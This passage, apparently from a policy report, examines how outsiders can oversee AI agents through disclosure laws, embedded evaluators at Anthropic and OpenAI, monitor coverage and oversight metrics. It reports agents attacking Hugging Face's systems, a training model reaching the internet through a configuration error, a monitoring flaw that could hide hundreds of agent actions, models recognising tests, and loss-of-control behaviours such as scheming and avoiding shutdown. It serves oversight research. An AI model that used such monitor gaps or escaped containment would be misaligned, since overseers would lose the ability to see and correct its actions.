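Companies can share the rest through publication, access on request or standing access. A bank might publish how many accounts its agent opened in error last year. It might also give a regulator the trace of one run on request. With standing access, an examiner who works at the bank could open any trace without asking. A regulator relying on requests could miss an unreported fault because it would not know which trace to request, but the examiner might come across it.

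| Outsider | What they need | What they usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Person or firm an agent acts on | To know that an agent acted, whose it was, what it did and whom to contact | Their own logs, and a notice if the developer or deployer finds the fault and sends one |
| Independent evaluator | Unreleased models, their reasoning, internal traces, and freedom to choose what to test and publish | Released models and, at a few companies, access on negotiated terms |
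| Regulator | A list of the companies and systems it oversees, the evidence behind safety claims, prompt incident reports | Summaries and incident reports that the company writes |
| The public | Conclusions from someone independent who has checked the evidence | Documents that companies choose to publish, and news reports |

Outsiders can learn from what developers publish. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the kinds of failure the company tests for, such as getting around restrictions and misleading users about obstacles. It also reports the surprising result that models that often think about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison, because it depends on records of real use that only the company has.

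### What companies publish about their agents

The *2025 AI Agent Index* is a broad survey of what companies disclose. Its researchers selected 30 leading agents from those available by December 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). They used public information and emails with the companies to document each agent's origins, design, capabilities, ecosystem and safety features. They also checked which agents sign their requests. The table combines figures from the AI Agent Index website and the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

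| What the company had disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results for the agent's capabilities | 9 |
| Information about testing by a third party | 7 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Weaknesses to prompt injection | 2 |

The researchers also graded the agents' autonomy on a scale up to Level 5. Chat agents, which take turns with the user, were at Levels 1 to 3. Browser agents were at Levels 4 and 5, where the user has little chance to intervene during a task. Agents on business platforms were at Levels 1 and 2 while someone was setting them up, but often ran at Levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an event could trigger them without human involvement.

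The AI Agent Index classed 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Companies had published safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of the 13: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train the underlying model. Most of the other agents run on a model from one of those companies, and their makers often leave safety reporting to the model's supplier. Staufer, who led the work, says in the Cambridge article that many companies "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model. A bank that buys an agent may therefore find many published tests of the model but none of the agent with its tools attached.

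These figures measure how much companies disclosed, not how much they tested. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing anything, or chosen a flattering benchmark to publish. The sample consists of prominent products, so it provides little evidence about the agents that firms build for themselves. Comparisons between countries also rely on small numbers. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard, and one more company publishing either could have doubled that count.

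When an agent uses another firm's systems, that firm would benefit most from knowing how the agent behaves there. An online shop, for example, might want to know whether a buying agent retries a failed payment once or a hundred times. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that most companies in the survey disclose little about such behavior.

### Why internal deployment is harder to see

A released product generates evidence that its developer does not control, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by the developer's staff generates none of this evidence. Outsiders may not know such a model exists until it breaks into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

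Internal agents can also be riskier than the products built on the same model. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let an agent read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Employees can also rewrite an agent's instructions in ways that customers cannot. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects everyone later, because a company that uses its best model to design the next one shapes future products out of public view.

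Regulators usually assume that a company develops a product, assesses it and then releases it. An internal model may never have a release date. Staff might try it on a few experiments in January, connect it to more tools in February and rely on it by March. If the company assessed the model in January and judged each later change too small to report, the assessment would be badly out of date by spring.

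Even a regulator with strong powers may be unable to use them. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But to make a request, the department has to know that the company has a model the law covers, and it doesn't know this when the model is purely internal.

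### What the law makes visible, and to whom

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the rules would probably cover the bank's account-opening agent if it decided on overdrafts. Under Articles 12 and 19, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also monitor performance after release (Gauci, 2026, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*). These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force").

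The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Kwon and Casper think these obligations probably cover internal use in most cases, because the Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", and its recitals treat a model inside such a system as being on the market. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not extend to a company speeding up its own product development. Nobody has tested this reading in practice. The accompanying code of practice ties the most detailed reports to placing a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the authorities would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents.

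California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither law gives the state a way to check them. Both laws also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term.

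| Instrument | What comes to light | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Event logs, performance after release, serious incidents | Provider and deployer; authorities for incidents and on request |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Safety framework, serious incidents; detailed model reports for marketed models | EU authorities |
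| California SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal risk; critical safety incidents within 15 days | State officials; the public sees the safety framework and reports on released models |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers | State officials, with a similar public part |
| White House accord | Whatever outside auditors report under their agreements | Depends on each agreement |

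SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report concerns, and requires an anonymous channel for those reports. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. New York's advantage is a register that lets officials see which companies to watch, though not which models those companies run internally. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026). Both states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

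A reporting deadline can only shorten the wait after the developer has found the incident. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have made a report due on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have made it due on 15 August. But both laws require the report to go to the state rather than to the organisation whose system the agent entered. It is also doubtful that the breach would have counted as a critical safety incident. Gauci, citing a report by the US standards agency NIST, notes that incident reporting for AI still lacks agreed definitions and criteria.

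Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026). Its effect on what outsiders can see depends almost entirely on what each company agrees with its auditors.

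Lawsuits may also bring records into public view, but more slowly and only after the harm has happened. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Proposals for standing access

Periodic reports soon go out of date when a system changes every week. A specification from the European standards body ETSI replaces them with repeated cycles of measurement, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026). Software collects logs, test results and model parameters, compares them with set requirements and updates the system's compliance status. A cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event, such as a model update. An outside auditor can have access to the reports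 and evidence. This would suit rules that a program can check, such as whether every new account has a credit score, but would be less useful for finding misbehaviour that no such rule covers.

METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, want outside evaluators to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, would have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier. Such tests also don't show how the company's procedures work, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, so evaluators need evidence from real internal use.

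METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR went further in an October 2026 proposal, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes as a method for working out the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. The method involves a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR says that people running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

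The experiments matter because a survey of recorded misbehaviour contains only what someone caught. An evaluator could estimate the rest by searching independently, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. Suppose the company's records list 30 incidents. The evaluator reads a random sample of traces without looking at those records and finds ten incidents, of which four are on the company's list. If the list contains about 40% of all incidents, the total is

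30 × (10 ÷ 4) = 75

so the records would have missed 45. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If the evaluator's tools tend to overlook the same subtle incidents as the company's monitor, more than four of the ten will be on the list and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also needs a large sample of complete transcripts, and the computing power to have AI models read them.

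Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start instead from the developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report the results publicly. A claim such as "our monitor would detect an agent that disabled its own logging" is easy to test, and one counterexample refutes it. But evaluators might never look at a risk that the developer has made no claim about. METR's survey would be better at finding those risks but harder to finish, since nobody can say in advance what it has to cover.

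### What outside evaluators have found

METR carried out a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR said that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers cannot check this, but they can see whether METR thought the missing material mattered.

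In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim about the risk. It criticised the survey's size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

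Small surveys are weak evidence that something is rare. If all 20 people in a survey answered "no", the true share of "yes" in the wider population could still be as high as 14%, because at that share a random sample of 20 would contain no "yes" answers about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). One miscounted answer would also change the survey's result by five percentage points.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports of the model automating any major field, not by Anthropic's evidence. The review was still useful, because Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and because a company that reaches the right conclusion from poor evidence may well reach the wrong one when a later model is more capable.

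Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a test of the monitor in Claude Code that decides whether an agent's next action can go ahead. Apollo inserted faults of varying severity into real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks, and simulated agents that tried to cause harm. Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations. The test also raised questions that test scores alone can't settle, such as whether a monitor should step in when an agent writes a risky change or only when the agent tries to publish it. Apollo plans to repeat such tests whenever a developer releases a new version of its monitor or its models become more dangerous.

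METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its internal monitoring system. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A coverage figure such as OpenAI's 99.9% may not reveal such a gap, because it describes normal operation and not what an agent could do to avoid the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

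### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

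Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level.

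OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

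| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, announced in November | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The internal monitoring system | Four claims about models subverting control | The company's own alignment tests |
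| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Some technical staff | Employees OpenAI has authorised | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Results on released models only |
| Can evaluators disclose that redactions affected the findings? | Yes | Not independently | Yes | Yes |

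METR's first task under the November agreement is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can choose its own priorities within that run and will see training records and the monitor's flags. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activations, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. He welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

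Critics have focused on who evaluators can talk to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, accuses the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

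Altman's phrase does not describe the access these assessors have, and Transluce's own statement makes that clear for its project. But narrow access can still produce useful findings, since the two researchers found the monitoring gaps in three weeks. The restriction on conversations may be more worrying. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

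Wide access does not guarantee an open result either, as the heavy redactions in METR's November analysis of Anthropic showed.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor or become targets for spies. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI with an escort, on devices that never left the building. If 2,000 employees already have similar access, six evaluators who follow the same rules add only 0.3% to the number of people who could leak something. This slightly understates the risk, because an evaluator may work inside one developer this month and its rival the next. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for this reason.

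Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators can study material the company could not safely publish, then share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than management will see them. Kwon and Casper point to inspectors who work inside American nuclear plants and to drug companies that submit detailed trial results before selling a drug. But the law requires those arrangements, and nuclear plants cannot choose their inspectors.

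Developers can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing information. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise without seeing what was withheld. A third party who could inspect disputed redactions would help.

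### Who evaluates, and who pays

In a letter on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter and Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Whether Accenture meets the letter's condition on other business depends on how much other business it has with Anthropic.

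METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew access, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its wording. Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator five months after METR's critical review, which is some evidence against this concern, but other developers don't have to do the same.

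Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing some agents on a single security benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Evaluators also depend, as the Hugging Face investigators did, on AI tools that need evaluation too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that trust in a result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. Embedded evaluators' results are hard to reproduce because only people with the same access could repeat the work. Solaiman also wants clearer standards for who is qualified to evaluate what.

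### The power of whoever watches

Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the records of a bank's agents are spread across companies that do not share them. Combining these records would make faults easier to find, but would also give whoever held them a detailed view of the bank's customers, suppliers and plans. Any log creates some risk of surveillance. Standing access to several developers' traffic would increase that risk, and could let an evaluator influence which companies the public trusts.

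Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. The field is already close to that, since METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and leads several of the arrangements above. If METR's methods fail to detect some kind of misbehaviour, all four companies could pass its assessments with the same fault, just as two similar monitors can miss the same attack.

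Using more evaluators would reduce this danger only if they worked differently from one another, and each would need its own people, computing power and access. Authorities could also limit what any evaluator sees. To check whether a monitor works, an evaluator needs traces with known faults, which a developer can often supply without customers' data. Looking for unknown misbehaviour requires real traces, but the evaluator could start with a random sample with names removed.

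## Comparing capability growth with oversight

In September 2026, senior figures at two leading developers warned that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown days later. The reasoning behind such calls has four steps:

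1. The harm AI agents could do grows with their capability, the number of actions they take and how much they can reach.
2. Oversight reduces this harm only if someone sees an action, understands it and can correct it in time.
3. People can measure capability and oversight well enough to compare them.
4. So if capability grows without matching oversight, developers and deployers have a reason to narrow agents' access or slow deployment.

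The fourth step needs a further assumption, which is that the harm avoided is worth the cost of waiting.

### Whether better models need less watching

More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes, in which case they could do more work with less supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility for companies that use AI to do AI research and development (R&D). It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve, which better models could narrow by making fewer errors. Agents also leave logs that human researchers don't, and companies can monitor agents more continuously than most employees would accept.

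However, if agents take eight times as many actions, the share that are harmful must fall to one-eighth of its earlier level to keep the number of harmful actions constant. If each action also has higher stakes, the share must fall further to keep total harm from rising.

A company also has to show that the rate of harmful actions is low. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300,000 actions has about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company would therefore have to check about 300,000 actions and find none harmful to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. For a rate eight times lower, it would have to check 2.4 million. This works only if the checks recognise harmful actions, so any evidence that a model needs less oversight depends on how good the checks are.

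OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it is still training and testing a model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

### Whether containment could replace oversight

Limiting an agent's access prevents some harm even when no one is monitoring it, so a developer could respond to growing capability by building stronger barriers instead of better monitors. OpenAI does some of this. It believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems.

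Barriers can fail without anyone noticing, though. OpenAI concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Without the monitor, OpenAI might have kept believing the barrier was working.

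Containment also becomes less effective as agents do more useful work. OpenAI relies on it most during training, when a model needs little access to the outside world. As a model gains access during deployment, the company relies more on alignment and other controls.

The second premise holds for oversight, but oversight is not the only way to reduce harm. The comparison should be between what an agent can do within its limits and how well people oversee what it does within them.

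### Metrics for oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research at AI developers. Some measure how much of the research AI does or how fast it improves. The table covers the six most directly relevant to oversight and permissions.

| Metric | What it counts | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of planted sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | The developer, in a copy of its working systems | A model told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
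| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | The developer, by surveying staff at each sign-off; governments, through confidential reports | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time that people spend on each activity, including checking AI's work | The developer, with time-tracking software that outsiders could build | An hour of skimming counts as much as an hour of careful review |
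| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, grouped by level of review, and how long people took to find them | The developer, by tagging AI's work and following it up | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's errors |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The developer; governments, through confidential reports | Attempts that nobody detects are missing from the count |
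| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each requires | The developer, by collecting rules from its teams | Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them |

The other eight metrics are:

- performance on AI research tasks
- comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on those tasks
- tests for misaligned behaviour
- how much less computing a given level of performance requires each year
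- staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work
- the number and performance of researchers
- how a company divides its computing power among activities
- computing's share of research spending

A few of these are also relevant to oversight. For example, a fall in the number of researchers could leave fewer people to check AI's work.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with permission lists, researchers' time and surveys about high-stakes decisions, which are the easiest metrics to collect. Retrospectives require the most effort, but they are the only metric on the list that tracks the oversight gap directly. Suppose staff review 500 of an agent's code changes and leave another 500 unreviewed. If 2% of the reviewed changes later turn out to have serious defects, compared with 5% of the others, review seems to have removed 60% of the defects. But if staff chose to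 review the more difficult changes, the true benefit could be larger.

Comparing two metrics can resolve some ambiguities. Suppose a company records 40 subversion incidents one quarter and 80 the next. If red-teaming shows that its checks caught 40% of attempts in the first quarter and 80% in the second, the estimated number of attempts is 100 in both quarters, and the rise in incidents reflects better detection. The estimate fails if the attempts planted by the red team are easier to catch than real ones.

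Most of these metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so by the time they look worrying, a company may have few good options left. Permission lists, however, let a company see a planned increase in an agent's authority before granting it.

### Indicators of automation and of lost control

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They sort indicators into general capabilities, tests of AI research skills, and signs of automation inside companies. They mark three indicators as both especially feasible to collect and especially valuable: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is progressing, and what researchers say about their own work.

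Only one CSET indicator, the size and sophistication of the tasks people delegate to AI, deals closely with oversight. It could include how often people review the work or intervene. The workshop rated this indicator especially valuable but not especially feasible.

Toner and colleagues also doubt that better data would settle how fast AI will improve. One group of experts expects automation to speed up research, which then produces better AI and more automation. Another expects the tasks that AI cannot do to hold everything up. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole goes

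1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, and it can never go more than five times faster however quick the AI becomes. The first group would reply that AI will soon do the remaining 20% too. Until that happens or clearly fails to happen, both views fit the same data.

This dispute matters less for oversight than for forecasting, because a company can measure how often its monitor misses harmful actions without knowing how capable next year's models will be.

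The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Its seven indicators are kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
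- drifting gradually away from aligned behaviour

Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, show how far these behaviours have spread. At Level 1 the behaviours occur only in research or controlled tests, at Level 3 they form a consistent pattern across real deployments, and at Level 5 people can no longer correct the system.

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale, which seems to be based on the assumption that a test has no effects outside it. The agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed another company's live systems, and measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4.

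CSET's indicators could reveal rapid automation even if no agent misbehaved, while the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators cover misbehaviour at any level of automation. Neither set measures how much misbehaviour a company's checks would miss, so the warning level could stay low because nobody was looking for misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues come closest to measuring this, with red-teaming and retrospectives.

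### How much research AI leads

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures delegation, and people still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude rates its own contribution could affect the whole series.

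The figure measures how much responsibility Claude had, but not how well people supervised it. Two companies could both report 26% even if staff at one checked every result and staff at the other checked almost none. Combining the index with retrospectives would show whether defects became more common as Claude led more of the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents' total running time was below total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. At that ratio, having one person watch each agent as it ran would take about three watchers for every researcher.

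OpenAI also found that in the previous six months, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention, so people were still guiding the work. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote.

Some changes could weaken oversight without showing up in any of these numbers. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments reported declining attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. OpenAI's staff say agents excel at this kind of troubleshooting, which saves time. But Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

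### Capability trends beside oversight measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months.

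METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The measure has reached that limit, as METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached 48 hours by October, three times the 16-hour limit.

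Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index shows steady progress after the METR measure reached its limit, but a point on it does not correspond to a fixed amount of risk.

In November, Pachocki proposed a third measure, the logarithm of perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next token). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that for the company's models, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to emerge as this number falls, though nobody could have predicted which would appear at each level.

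Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. It does not reflect improvements from reasoning in writing, as Pachocki acknowledges in remarks quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet METR's horizon for GPT-5, released during that period, was 214 minutes, about 60 times that of GPT-4. A limit based only on perplexity would not have registered nearly all of this growth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Microsoft's head of AI that developers' scores are not directly comparable because their test data differ.

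The oversight figures are much patchier.

| Measure | Published figures | Does it show a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, March 2023 to February 2026 | Yes, up to the 16-hour ceiling |
| Epoch's index | 125.8 to 167, March 2023 to September 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | About 0.99 to below 0.8 | Yes, for one company |
| Anthropic's index | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Yes, but over only six months |
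| Human interventions | 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session at Anthropic, August to December 2025 | A short one, with an ambiguous meaning |
| Control over written reasoning | 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra | Two models, and only a proxy for monitorability |
| Monitor coverage | OpenAI: 99.9% of internal coding traffic in March; all frontier training runs and evaluations, and internal Codex use, by October | No, because the traffic differs |
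| Time from action to alert | A few incidents, simulations and targets | No |
| Catch rate in real use | No regular figures from OpenAI or Anthropic | No |
| Defects that pass human review | No regular figures from OpenAI or Anthropic | No |

Several organisations can test a released model, but they can test its developer's monitors and reviewers only if the developer gives them access. This largely explains the imbalance. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure AI safety. A company could start by publishing the same few figures every quarter.

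OpenAI already collects data that could help measure its oversight. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers screen most of the activity the company monitors, and a random 5% of what they pass goes on to further review. If reviewers found three faults in that sample one month, the classifiers would have passed about 60 in total. Publishing this estimate monthly would show whether the classifiers were getting better or worse, though it would exclude faults that the reviewers also missed. OpenAI would need a separate estimate for frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic, which skip the classifiers.

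### Objections to comparing the two

Capability and oversight are measured in hours, index points and coverage percentages, which share no unit, so it is hard to tell whether oversight has kept up. If capability rose and every measure of oversight fell, the gap would clearly be widening even without a common unit. But in 2026, OpenAI's monitoring covered more of its activity while its models' written reasoning became less informative. Deciding which change matters more requires a common unit, and the number of harmful actions that nobody catches is a reasonable choice.

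Most of the figures also come from companies with an interest in the result. These companies might overstate automation to attract investors or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, understate it to avoid regulation. Outside evaluators can check some figures, and companies could hire independent organisations to collect data by a common method.

A company can also meet a target without becoming safer. Suppose its agents run a million sessions and its monitor skips 1,000 of them. Coverage is 99.9%, but if the skipped sessions include all those in which agents attack test systems, the monitor misses the most dangerous work. Reporting coverage separately for each level of risk would make such a gap much harder to hide.

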